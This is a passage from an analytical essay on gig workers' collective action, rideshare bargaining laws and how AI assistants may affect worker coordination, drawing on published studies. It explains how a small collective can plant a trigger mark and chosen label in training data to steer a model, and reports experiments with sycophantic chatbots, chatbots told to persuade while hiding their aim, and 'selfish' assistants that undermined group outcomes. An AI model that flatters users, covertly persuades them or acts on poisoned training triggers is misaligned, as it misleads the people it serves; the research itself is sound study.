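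DoorDash discouraged refusals through its Top Dasher programme, which gave privileges to couriers who, among other things, accepted at least 70% of their offers. The evidence that #DeclineNow raised pay comes largely from members' own accounts of their earnings. A courier who holds out for $7 may earn more per order but wait longer, so a fair test would compare the hourly earnings of participants and non-participants in the same area.

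### How small a group can steer a learning system

#DeclineNow targeted a price that rises after each refusal. Many platforms also use models that learn from their users' data, and a group can try to change what such a model learns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) set out the theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*.

A firm trains a model to predict a label *y* from a record's features *x*, such as a freelancer's skills from a résumé. Some users form a collective and alter their own records by an agreed rule. In the simplest strategy, each member adds an unusual mark to their record, such as a rare character repeated through the résumé, and attaches a label *y\** that the collective has chosen. The firm then trains its model on these records and everyone else's unaltered ones. The collective succeeds to the extent that the model then predicts *y\** for people who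 add the mark.

Hardt and colleagues proved a minimum level of success:

*S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)*

- *S(α)* is the probability that the model predicts *y\** for a randomly chosen person who adds the mark.
- *α* (alpha) is the collective's share of the people whose data the firm uses.
- *ξ* (xi) is the share of ordinary records that would have carried the mark anyway.
- *Δ* (delta) measures how far the ordinary data favour some other label over *y\** when the mark is present. It is the largest gap in probability between the most likely label and *y\**, and can't exceed 1.
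- *ε* (epsilon) measures how far the firm's model is from the best possible one for its data. It is zero for a perfect learner.

Suppose a service has 100,000 users and 1,000 of them join the collective, so *α* is 1%. Suppose also that one ordinary record in 1,000 already carries the mark, *Δ* is 1, the worst case, and *ε* is 0. About 99 of the 99,000 non-members then have the mark. The formula gives 1 − 99 × 0.001, so the collective succeeds at least 90.1% of the time. With only 200 members, the guaranteed success rate falls to about 50%. A tiny group can succeed because its records compete only with the few others that carry the mark.

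The researchers also trained a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing platform and found that very small collectives could control its predictions.

This is encouraging for small groups, but drivers and couriers usually can't choose such a convenient mark, because the platform writes their job offers, whereas freelancers write their own résumés. The couriers in #DeclineNow could only respond to a low price, which is common. If half of all records had the mark, the same formula would guarantee 50% success only once half of the users had joined. The theorem also assumes that the firm keeps training on the altered data and doesn't filter it out. Even if a group changes the model's predictions, its members may not get a raise.

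*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Kalle and colleagues, 2025) studied collectives whose members don't all carry out the strategy correctly. In some experiments, enough of this noise cut success from 100% to just under 60%. A group could do worse than one half its size if it had four times as much noise. A campaign may therefore do better without recruits who misunderstand the plan.

Firms can also add noise, even for good reasons. In *Crowding Out The Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) examined training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model and adds random noise. This method protected individuals but made it harder for a collective to influence the model.

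Separate groups can also reduce each other's effectiveness. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Vincent and colleagues ran experiments with text classifiers and recommender systems. A collective that did well alone could lose up to 75% of its effectiveness when a second collective pursued its own goal at the same time. Two drivers' groups with different minimum prices might similarly undermine each other without knowing the other existed.

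### Laws that let contractors bargain

Companies don't have to negotiate when app workers log off or decline orders. American labor law protects the right of employees to organize, but not that of independent contractors, and contractors who agree on prices can violate competition law. Since 2024, three states have created a separate right to organize for ride-hailing drivers. British Columbia, in Canada, changed the drivers' legal status instead.

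| Place | Drivers covered | Legal basis | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | More than 70,000 | Ballot measure, November 2024; no employee status | Union certified in spring 2026; talks since August |
| California | About 800,000 | Law of October 2025; no employee status | Union certified on September 9, 2026 |
| Illinois | About 100,000 | Law of August 2026; no employee status | Law passed |
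| Victoria, British Columbia | About 1,000 | Platform workers treated as employees | Contract in April 2026 |

The totals for the three states come from the campaigns or the unions themselves. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) describes the Victoria contract, which covers Uber drivers, as the first of its kind in North America.

A union that wants to represent drivers first has to find them, and the companies have the only complete lists. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) requires each large ride-hailing company to give a state agency, the Public Employment Relations Board, the names and known contact details of every driver who has completed at least 20 rides in the past six months. Companies must do this every three months. The board works out the median number of rides and counts drivers at or above it as "active". Only active drivers' signatures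 count towards certifying a union. The legislature set the cutoff because many drivers have only a brief or occasional connection with the work.

*Transportation network company drivers* (2025), the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's analysis of the bill, describes the next steps. A union with signatures from 10% of active drivers receives the board's list. With 30%, it can become the representative of every driver in the state, but if it has less than a majority, the board must first wait 30 days. During that time, a rival union can force an election by showing 30% support, and so can a driver with evidence that 30% of drivers don't want a union.

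Suppose 400,000 drivers have completed 20 rides. About 200,000 of them are active, so a union needs 20,000 signatures for the list and 60,000 for certification. Those 60,000 are only 15% of the 400,000, about the same share as joined the smaller courier strikes in Turin and England, and signing a card is much easier than giving up a day's pay. The thresholds are lower in Massachusetts, where 5% of active drivers is enough for the list and 25% for recognition, according to the official summary of the ballot measure. "Active" again means roughly the busier half.

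Employees in British Columbia instead come under the ordinary labor code, which generally allows a union to be certified without a vote once 55% of the proposed bargaining unit have joined. This threshold is much higher, but it applied to about 1,000 drivers in one area rather than a whole state.

The California union reached its second threshold soon after getting the list. SEIU 1021 (2026), a local of the Service Employees International Union, which backed the campaign, reported that drivers announced on May 12, 2026, that they had petitioned the state after gathering tens of thousands of signatures over several months. By late June the union was using the list to contact drivers, Wolverton (2026) reported in the *San Francisco Examiner* article *SEIU-backed group takes big step in unionizing Uber, Lyft drivers*. On August 7 the board told the union that it had passed 30%. The timing suggests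 that the list helped a great deal, but the union may already have had well over 10% when it applied, and it had money and staff that most drivers' groups lack.

Once a union reached 10%, the companies also had to send their drivers a neutral notice, written by the board, that the union was seeking to represent them. A driver who got the notice could reasonably assume that other drivers had got it too, so the notice served partly as the kind of public announcement Chwe describes.

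The free-rider problem remains because dues are voluntary and the union must represent every driver fairly, including non-members. The law lets a union represent 800,000 people with signatures from a small minority, but it gives the rest little reason to pay dues.

### Bargaining without employee status

Drivers' groups disagree about whether this is a good bargain. Ride-hailing companies spent more than $200 million promoting Proposition 22, the 2020 California ballot measure that keeps drivers as contractors. Leathley (2026), in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*, reports that the bargaining law passed as part of a deal with the companies, alongside a bill reducing the insurance they must provide. Uber called the bargaining law a "historic compromise" that preserves drivers' independence, according to CBS's Turner (2026), in *California Uber, Lyft drivers win union recognition*.

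Supporters of the new laws can point out that the campaigns in the three states claim almost a million drivers between them, and that bargaining across an entire industry stops companies from undercutting each other. In California, the agreement will bind every large company once firms with 80% of rides, including the two biggest, approve it. Fong worries, however, that unions could end up legitimizing the companies' use of contractors while drivers go without a minimum wage or other employee protections.

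Rideshare Drivers United's *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026) makes a similar complaint from inside the movement. The group, which says it has more than 20,000 members in California, puts drivers' average earnings, by its own estimate, at less than $6 an hour after expenses and unpaid waiting. A contract would have to roughly triple that to reach the state's minimum wage. The group argues that New York City's drivers, who have no right to bargain, have done better through regulation that sets a minimum rate per mile and minute and accounts for waiting and expenses. Individual drivers describe earnings similar to the group's estimate. In *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026), Margarita Penalosa, who drives full time in Los Angeles, says she now nets between $6 and $10 an hour, down from $30 eight years ago.

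The terms of the California law give the critics a good argument on pay. According to the Senate committee's analysis, if the two sides fail to agree, an arbitrator can make binding recommendations on certain subjects, including appeals against deactivation (the closing of a driver's account). The arbitrator's recommendations on pay above the Proposition 22 minimum are not binding, and each company keeps exclusive control of its pricing and algorithm. However, the required subjects of negotiation include what drivers learn about each trip from offers and earnings receipts. Better receipts could give drivers some of the data that British drivers had to obtain through individual legal requests.

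Rideshare Drivers United also objects to the law's criteria for choosing among unions. To qualify, an organization must have experience negotiating collective agreements or belong to one that has it. Contractors previously had no right to such agreements, so a group that drivers built themselves could qualify only by joining an established union. Rideshare Drivers United says that SEIU then claimed sole jurisdiction over the drivers within the AFL-CIO, which ruled out other partners. Thousands of drivers had signed the group's cards, but it could not get onto a ballot.

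Contract talks between Massachusetts rideshare drivers and Uber and Lyft give an early picture of what bargaining is like. Solis (2026), in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*, describes a bargaining committee of 100 drivers. The union's members speak at least eight languages, and some bring interpreters or rely on each other to catch up. By mid-November the two sides had tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration, disagreed about what should happen before a deactivation, and had not yet discussed pay. Drivers said the app had locked them out for shaving or for sharing a name with another driver. Lyft replied that drivers should have meaningful recourse, but that it must be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns. Thousands of drivers then rallied in Boston, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026).

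So far only the drivers with employee status, those in Victoria, have a contract. That isn't strong evidence that employee status works better, because Victoria's drivers are few, deal with one company and started earlier. Recognition doesn't guarantee a contract either. Amazon workers on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022 and still have no contract (Stocktonia, 2026). Under the California law, though, either side can ask for mediation 210 days after the first request to bargain, and for arbitration if mediation fails. The fairest comparison will be of pay in Victoria with pay in Massachusetts or California, once all three have contracts.

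### What an assistant could and couldn't supply

The couriers who struck had a change in pay that everyone could see, somewhere to discuss it out of a manager's hearing, and a few people who knew each other well enough to start. An assistant can't cause such a change, but one with many workers' records might detect a hidden pay cut. It could also help workers discuss their pay by putting those with the same complaint in touch. But if the platform ran the assistant, the company could listen in, which the couriers avoided by talking at waiting points and in private chats. The dinners after work would be hardest to replace, because they gave four or five couriers reason to trust each other before any of them took a risk.

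Software is better suited to carrying out a plan that people have already agreed on. A courier who is tired or short of money may accept a $5 order, while an assistant could decline everything under $7 all day. If thousands of couriers used the same rule, fewer lapses would weaken the collective. But the assistant would have to follow the group's rule even when a $5 order was the best choice for its user at that moment. An assistant told to maximize that courier's earnings would accept the order and leave other couriers to decline low offers.

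Assistants could also help with a recognition campaign by explaining what signing a card means, in any language drivers speak, and by interpreting at meetings. They could not supply the statewide contact list, which exists because the law forces companies to hand it over, but a popular assistant could help a union get it. If a fifth of California's active drivers used the assistant and half of them agreed to sign, the union would have the 10% it needs without having met any of them. It would then have everyone's phone number, but would still have to find out which drivers would answer a call, come to a meeting or log off.

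## When people take complaints to an assistant instead of to each other

When couriers in Turin and England complained in their group chats, the other members could see that someone else was unhappy too. A courier who took the same complaint to a personal AI assistant might get a more useful reply, but no other courier would see the complaint. If enough couriers did this, each could believe that few others minded the new pay system, even if many did.

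This argument combines three assumptions, any of which could be true without the others: that people who ask an assistant stop asking each other, that assistants favour remedies a person can pursue alone, and that answers tailored to each user leave a group with no shared account of the problem.

Research on how assistants affect people other than their users has largely overlooked people who share a grievance and never find out that they do. The 58 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed contain 118 examples of risk in five areas: confusing one speaker with another, leaking private information, coordinating groups badly, obeying the wrong person and disrupting social life around the user. None of these areas covers undiscovered shared grievances. The review could hardly have found such a case, because it included only studies in which another person became involved in the assistant's operation,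 for instance by sharing an account. That criterion excludes private conversations.

### Whether people stop asking each other

The best evidence that people turn to an assistant instead of to each other comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four similar sites: its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other four. Experts cut back about as much as beginners, and votes on posts hardly changed, so ChatGPT wasn't replacing only the weaker posts.

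People now ask far fewer questions on the site. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users asked 2.18 million questions in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. ChatGPT can't have caused the first part of that decline, and the site already had a reputation for hostile moderation. But questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the three years after it.

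Easy questions about popular subjects declined first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort a sample of questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But the total number of questions was shrinking. If Python questions declined as fast as questions on the whole site did between 2022 and 2025, the number of advanced ones fell by about 70% despite their growing share.

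Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found that activity fell markedly on Stack Overflow. On Reddit, which hosts thousands of topic forums, they found no such fall in those on the same programming topics. They attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. In their data, mainly newer users left Stack Overflow, which conflicts with what del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found. The conflict would matter to an organizer, because newcomers know the fewest people to ask.

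Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied forums closer to everyday disputes. They compared 26 advice forums, including r/legaladvice, r/LegalAdviceUK and r/careerguidance, with 90 hobby forums, such as r/knitting. Members of the hobby forums mostly post projects and photos, which a chatbot can't replace. From the six months beginning in December 2021 to the same months a year later, posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby forums. The margin of error excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%. An earlier study by Gao and Hahn had estimated a decline of about 8% in 17 Reddit advice forums.

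To see why studies disagree, Ibrahim and Zaki ran the same analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby forums after ChatGPT's release. They had been shrinking at the same rate for at least five years before that, so the drop alone is not good evidence that people switched to a chatbot.

Post totals could also stay steady as people left if AI-written posts replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki used AI-detection software and estimated that the share of AI-written posts had risen only two or three percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums. That difference is too small to hide even an 8% fall, though the software would miss disguised AI text.

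The main comparison ends in May 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. In 2024 and 2025 the advice forums were 24% busier relative to the hobby forums, but Google had begun sending readers to Reddit in new ways, so that rise is weak evidence about chatbots. The sample also has no forums for drivers, tenants or people who share an employer. Ibrahim and Zaki warn that private groups may behave differently.

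An assistant can usually offer something at once to a person who is stuck, whether with a programming question or a workplace complaint. However, a programmer who gets working code does not need to know whether anyone else had the same fault, whereas a driver asking "has anyone else's pay dropped?" can get an answer only from other drivers. Repeating a question adds nothing on a technical site, but the tenth driver to ask in a group chat why pay has fallen provides the strongest evidence so far of a general cut. If assistants absorb the most common questions first, as they seem to have done on Stack Overflow, they could keep the most widely shared complaints out of these chats.

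Even so, a moderate shift to assistants needn't silence a group. Suppose 200 drivers share a chat, and each independently has a 5% chance of complaining there about a pay cut, for an average of ten complaints. If 30% of them went to assistants instead, the average would fall to seven, and at least one driver would still almost certainly complain in the chat. But drivers might dismiss one or two complaints as bad luck. If they needed to see at least eight before they believed the cut was widespread, the chance of reaching eight would fall from 79% to 40%.

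Some complaints made to an assistant would never have reached coworkers anyway. Chen and colleagues report that some people who shared an AI account left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or moved to a private account because others could see their conversations. A driver who is afraid of the company may likewise tell an assistant things they would never have told a coworker.

*Coding Alone* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss it. Developers used to comment on and review other people's work more in the quarters when they produced more themselves. After mid-2022 that link weakened by about 44%, and among 237 developers who answered a survey, the change tracked when each had adopted AI. The change was greater for asking about faults than for contacting someone new. A weaker link between output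 and public discussion doesn't establish that developers talked less overall.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed personal problems with either a flattering AI, which agreed with whatever they thought, or a neutral one. After a single conversation, those who had used the flattering AI felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the flattering AI became nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, but did not spend measurably less time with them.

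The feeling of having talked enough is the closest result in these experiments to a complaint that goes no further than the assistant. The effect is modest, and the problems were personal, such as relationships and habits. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment with workers, which is to give some of them an assistant after a pay change and count who raises the change with a colleague.

### Whether assistants recommend acting alone

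British and Australian employment lawyers and officials report that workers are using chatbots to pursue individual complaints. In *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints*, a poll of 200 human resources professionals by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, 60% suspected that AI had played a part in at least one grievance (a formal complaint to an employer). A third believed an employee had used it to prepare a legal case. *Employment lawyers voice AI fears on tribunal claims* (McCulloch, 2025) quotes a solicitor who has seen a noticeable increase in the use of AI for both grievances and legal cases. The Sydney Morning Herald (2026) reported that Justice Adam Hatcher, the head of Australia's workplace tribunal, links a surge in claims to tools such as ChatGPT.

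This is weak evidence that assistants steer people away from joint action. Managers are guessing when they attribute a letter to AI, and law firms have an interest in presenting AI-written complaints as a problem that employers need help with. More importantly, these sources don't show what the workers would otherwise have done. Some might have gone to a union, but others would have kept quiet, and for them a grievance is a step towards speaking up. Still, if ten employees separately send much the same letter, the human resources department learns that the problem is widespread, while the employees may not find out that others share it.

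Chatbots may also make acting alone look more promising than it is. *AI-assisted grievances are here* (2025), advice to employers from another law firm, Lewis Silkin, says that AI often tells people what they want to hear, which can make them too hopeful about winning at a tribunal. An employee who expects to win alone has less reason to persuade colleagues to act together.

Experiments support the point about flattery, at least for quarrels between individuals. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. In one experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary dispute and then a reply from an AI. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI.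 People who got a flattering AI were less willing to repair the relationship than those who got a less flattering one, by 28% in the imaginary case and 10% in the real one. They were also more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 25% respectively.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found flattery, on average across 30 tasks, in conversations with both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. Telling people about it may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a dispute, and some of them saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

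However, flattery doesn't necessarily turn people against each other. In a follow-up with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people blamed the other person no more after one conversation with a flattering AI than after one with a neutral AI. This result may differ from Cheng and colleagues' partly because the flattering AI was compared with a different kind of AI. In Cheng and colleagues' imaginary disputes, the less flattering AI agreed with the human judges that the user was wrong, so its criticism probably caused some of the gap between the two groups.

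It is also unclear whether flattery would make workers with a grievance more or less likely to act together. Workers might be readier to strike if an assistant has convinced them they are right, since few people strike over a pay cut they think they deserved. But workers also have to get along with each other, and an assistant that simply agreed with drivers who blame newcomers for taking badly paid trips would make it harder for the two groups to organize together. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

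There doesn't appear to be any published audit of how often assistants suggest a union, a tenants' group or another joint remedy. One would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could write pairs of complaints, one probably shared and the other probably not, in which the user describes only their own experience:

| Setting | Others probably have the same problem | Probably an individual problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
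| Work | A driver earns less for the same hours | One completed trip is missing from a driver's statement |
| Housing | Radiators on a building's shared boiler keep going cold | A landlord keeps a departing tenant's deposit |
| Shopping | A phone bill includes a new monthly fee | A parcel arrives broken |

They would send each complaint to the main assistants many times, in different wordings, with and without a stored history of the user, and from countries with different laws. For each reply they would record whether it suggests checking if others are affected, whether it names a suitable group, and whether that advice comes first or at the end of a long list. With 400 replies to a complaint, a measured rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Experienced advisers from unions and legal aid offices could answer the same messages to provide a standard for comparison.

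The audit should measure how well an assistant's suggestions distinguish between the two columns, because a higher rate isn't always better. Recommending a campaign over a broken parcel, for example, would be poor advice. The audit should also include assistants supplied by employers, landlords and platforms, since they may answer differently from general ones.

### Whether tailored answers split the public

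Social media feeds selected information for each user long before assistants did. Large experiments on these feeds offer a comparison, although they measured political attitudes and not whether people noticed a shared grievance.

Experiments that changed people's Facebook feeds mostly found no effect on their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' personalized Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 users and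 cut the content some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Their 2025 paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports that this changed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Their 2026 paper, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, reports that switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off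 had no comparable effect. One reason was that users kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

That asymmetry makes the Facebook experiments less reassuring, because they removed or reduced personalization for people who had lived with it for years. They also changed the feeds of only a small sample, so they can't show what happens when everyone gets tailored information.

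Assistants could make collective action easier or harder than feeds do. A personalized feed still consists largely of other people's posts, so a driver scrolling through it may come across a colleague's complaint and see how many people liked it. An assistant's reply normally contains neither. But millions of people use the same few models, which may explain a pay cut in much the same way to everyone who asks. Assistants could then leave people with more similar views than feeds do. Similar views aren't enough for joint action, though, because an explanation that everyone reads in private isn't common knowledge.

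### Companion users in China

People who confide in AI every day can still act together, as users of AI companions in China did in 2026. AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or relatives, so they are among the most private uses of AI. On April 10, five Chinese state agencies issued rules for these services, effective July 15, and several large providers responded by restricting or closing the characters that users had created. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social media app, using 89 posts with more than 3,400 comments and replies.

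Users began by helping each other save what they could. They shared export tools, tutorials and technical advice, and set up a group for rescuing accounts and records. One person described how another member had sorted and preserved their chat history. Users also compared how companies had responded. According to their posts, Doubao, a chatbot owned by ByteDance, shut its characters down without offering a way to export conversations, while Qianwen allowed exports. Some concluded that the rules had not forced Doubao to act as it did. Others replied that the services were too different to compare.

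Users then made joint demands. They circulated complaint templates and hashtags, called for boycotts, and appealed to consumer agencies, regulators, the media and the courts. Many had first described the loss as like losing a loved one, but these appeals described it as a breach of consumer rights or the disposal of a user's digital property. Users proposed age checks, longer notice, complete exports and a right of appeal, and some said they would have paid reasonable charges to keep their companions.

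They also argued over tactics. Some Doubao users wanted to flood Maoxiang, another ByteDance companion service, with bad reviews to pressure the company. Maoxiang's users objected that this would endanger companions that had nothing to do with the dispute, and others warned that infighting would weaken everyone's case. Some called people who moved to Maoxiang traitors, much as strikers might condemn someone who crosses a picket line.

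Yuan and colleagues can't say how many users took part or whether the campaign achieved anything. They chose posts that discussed the closures, so people who grieved alone, or only told another chatbot, are missing. Of the 120 posts they selected, 31 had disappeared before they could collect the discussion. The study shows that heavy private use of AI doesn't rule out collective claims, but not whether such use makes them rarer.

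The circumstances were also unusually favourable. As with Foodora's announcement in Turin, the companies had told everyone about the change, and users knew the date it would happen. They already had a public place to talk that ByteDance didn't own. A driver whose pay has fallen gradually over several months has no such date, and could easily accept a plausible private explanation from an assistant without taking the complaint any further.

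## Whether assistants move people to join or hold back

A driver may know that hundreds of colleagues have had the same pay cut and still not sign the petition about it. Researchers have studied this step from knowing to acting more directly than the earlier ones, in experiments where people talked to an AI chatbot before deciding whether to sign, donate or cooperate. In the two largest experiments, however, the researchers had told the chatbot which choice to encourage.

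### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The researchers assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, run by organizations such as Save the Children and the Electoral Reform Society. Participants then chatted for about seven minutes with one of several leading AI models. The researchers had instructed most of the chatbots to get the participant to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization and click a button.

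In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. In the second, with 9,950 people in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. These effects are similar to, and often larger than, those in earlier trials of methods such as face-to-face canvassing, though the trials vary a lot.

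The second experiment used newer models, two different petitions and new strategies designed to get people to act. The new strategies probably don't explain the whole increase, because one strategy used in both experiments, giving people facts about the issue, raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second.

The chatbots had less effect when the action took money or effort. In the first experiment, they raised donations from participants' bonuses by 8 pence on average, or about 5% of the bonus. Participants could also raise money for the organization by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and a persuasive chatbot added only 2.3 clicks. Without the child poverty petition, that difference was not statistically significant. A chatbot that persuades people to sign a petition may therefore do little to persuade a driver to log off for a day.

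People could also sign without changing their minds much. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a strategy raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. This is weak evidence by itself, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, so a correlation had to be above about 0.7 to be significant, and all eight raised signing by fairly similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 points. But giving facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions, and it raised signing the least. Letting the model mix several approaches raised signing the most.

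In an exploratory analysis, the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mainly from people who already did. If this is right, the chatbots mobilized existing supporters to act once.

That could be very useful to a drivers' campaign, because many drivers already resent the pay system but have done nothing about it. Signing a union card takes about as long as signing a petition, but a driver may worry more about the company finding out. In California a union needs cards from 30% of active drivers, so an increase of 12.8 points would supply more than two-fifths of those cards.

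Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, but the union would have to get drivers to talk to the chatbot. Suppose a union has 10,000 supporters who haven't signed, and a conversation has the same effect on them as in the first experiment. The union would gain 1,280 signatures if they all talked to the chatbot, but only 64 if one in 20 did. The chatbots in the experiments also hid their purpose, and an open appeal from a union might work better or worse.

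Signing a petition also lacks much of what makes collective action difficult. Someone who signs loses nothing if nobody else does, while a driver who logs off alone in protest loses a day's pay.

### A game that a group can lose

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested assistants in a collective risk game, where each person's choice could cost the others money. They recruited 1,283 people to play five rounds in groups of about five. In each round, every player gets 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool to prevent an imaginary flood. The pool must reach six tokens per player, or 30 for a full group. If it does, players keep the tokens they held back. If it falls short, there is an 80% chance that everyone loses all their tokens for that round. Players can't talk to each other, and they learn the group's total but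 not who gave what.

Each token a player keeps is worth five cents. If all five players give six tokens, each earns 20 cents. If nobody gives anything, each has a one-in-five chance of keeping 50 cents, or 10 cents on average. A player does best by giving nothing while the other four fill the pool, which pays that player 50 cents for certain.

Even so, giving can be in a player's own interest. If the others put in 24 tokens, a player who adds six reaches the threshold and keeps four, which is more than the average of two left by giving nothing and relying on luck. If the others put in only 20, the player would have to give all 10 to reach the threshold, and so would do better to give nothing.

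Players in the control groups made one choice per round. In the other groups, players made a first choice, read a fixed message urging high contributions or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. Møller and colleagues instructed some assistants to encourage higher contributions and others to encourage lower ones. Each kind also had a personalized version, which picked its arguments based on the player's answers to a short questionnaire about how they preferred to divide resources with others.

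| What players got | Thresholds met per game, out of five | Average contribution, in tokens | Average bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (control) | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant, generic | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalized | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant, generic | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, personalized | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

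Groups with cooperative assistants met the threshold in about half a round more per game than the control groups. A fixed message made almost no difference, so the chance to reconsider can't explain the improvement.

The selfish assistants had a larger effect. Groups with the personalized version contributed 14% less on average than the control groups but met 46% fewer thresholds. The control groups had given only slightly more than they needed, so a small drop made many groups fail. One player reasoned that the group had reached 31 when they gave eight, so seven might still be enough. If two players had each given one less, the pool would have been 29 and missed the threshold.

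The selfish assistants also left their own users worse off. Players with the personalized version earned 49 cents on average, compared with 68 cents in the control groups.

The cooperative assistants' effect faded after the first round, although they kept encouraging players to give more. The gain over a whole game seems too large to have come from one round, so there may have been a smaller continuing effect that the study, with about 50 groups per condition, could not detect. The selfish assistants' effect remained significant throughout. Personalization made the cooperative assistants more effective in the first round but not over the whole game, where the generic version did slightly better.

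The assistants mostly moved people against their inclinations. Among players whose questionnaires showed a cooperative outlook, only the selfish assistants made a clear difference. Among more individualistic players, the personalized cooperative assistant significantly raised contributions.

Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but their comparison isn't quite even. The selfish assistants typically recommended giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones recommended only about one more. Players who started at around six tokens out of 10 also had more room to lower their contributions than to raise them. Once a group had missed the threshold, its members had some reason to expect it to fail again.

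Everyone in a group had the same kind of assistant, which is unlikely to be true of a city's drivers. If one player in a group of five follows a selfish assistant and gives nothing, the other four can still fill the pool by giving seven or eight tokens each. They then earn 15 or 10 cents, while the fifth earns 50. If two players give nothing, the other three have to give all their tokens to fill the pool. A selfish assistant could therefore serve its user well while few people have one and badly once many do.

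Neither this experiment nor the petition study tested an assistant that was simply loyal to its user. The selfish assistant was meant to lower the user's contribution, whereas a loyal one would have recommended giving six tokens if it predicted that the other players would put in 24. The stakes were also low, with a maximum bonus of $2.50 for the whole game, so the results may not apply to people who could lose a week's income.

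### Weaker results and a driving game

The success of the cooperative assistants is unusual. Møller and colleagues cite five earlier papers as evidence that AI does little or nothing to increase cooperation in such games, including *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination* (Qiao, Tabarrok, Zubrickas and Cason, 2026). They suggest that earlier assistants had little effect because they supplied information or strategic reasoning and did not try to persuade. The petition experiments also found that facts were comparatively ineffective at getting people to act. If this explanation is right, a personal assistant that only gives information may do little to move its user to join or hold back.

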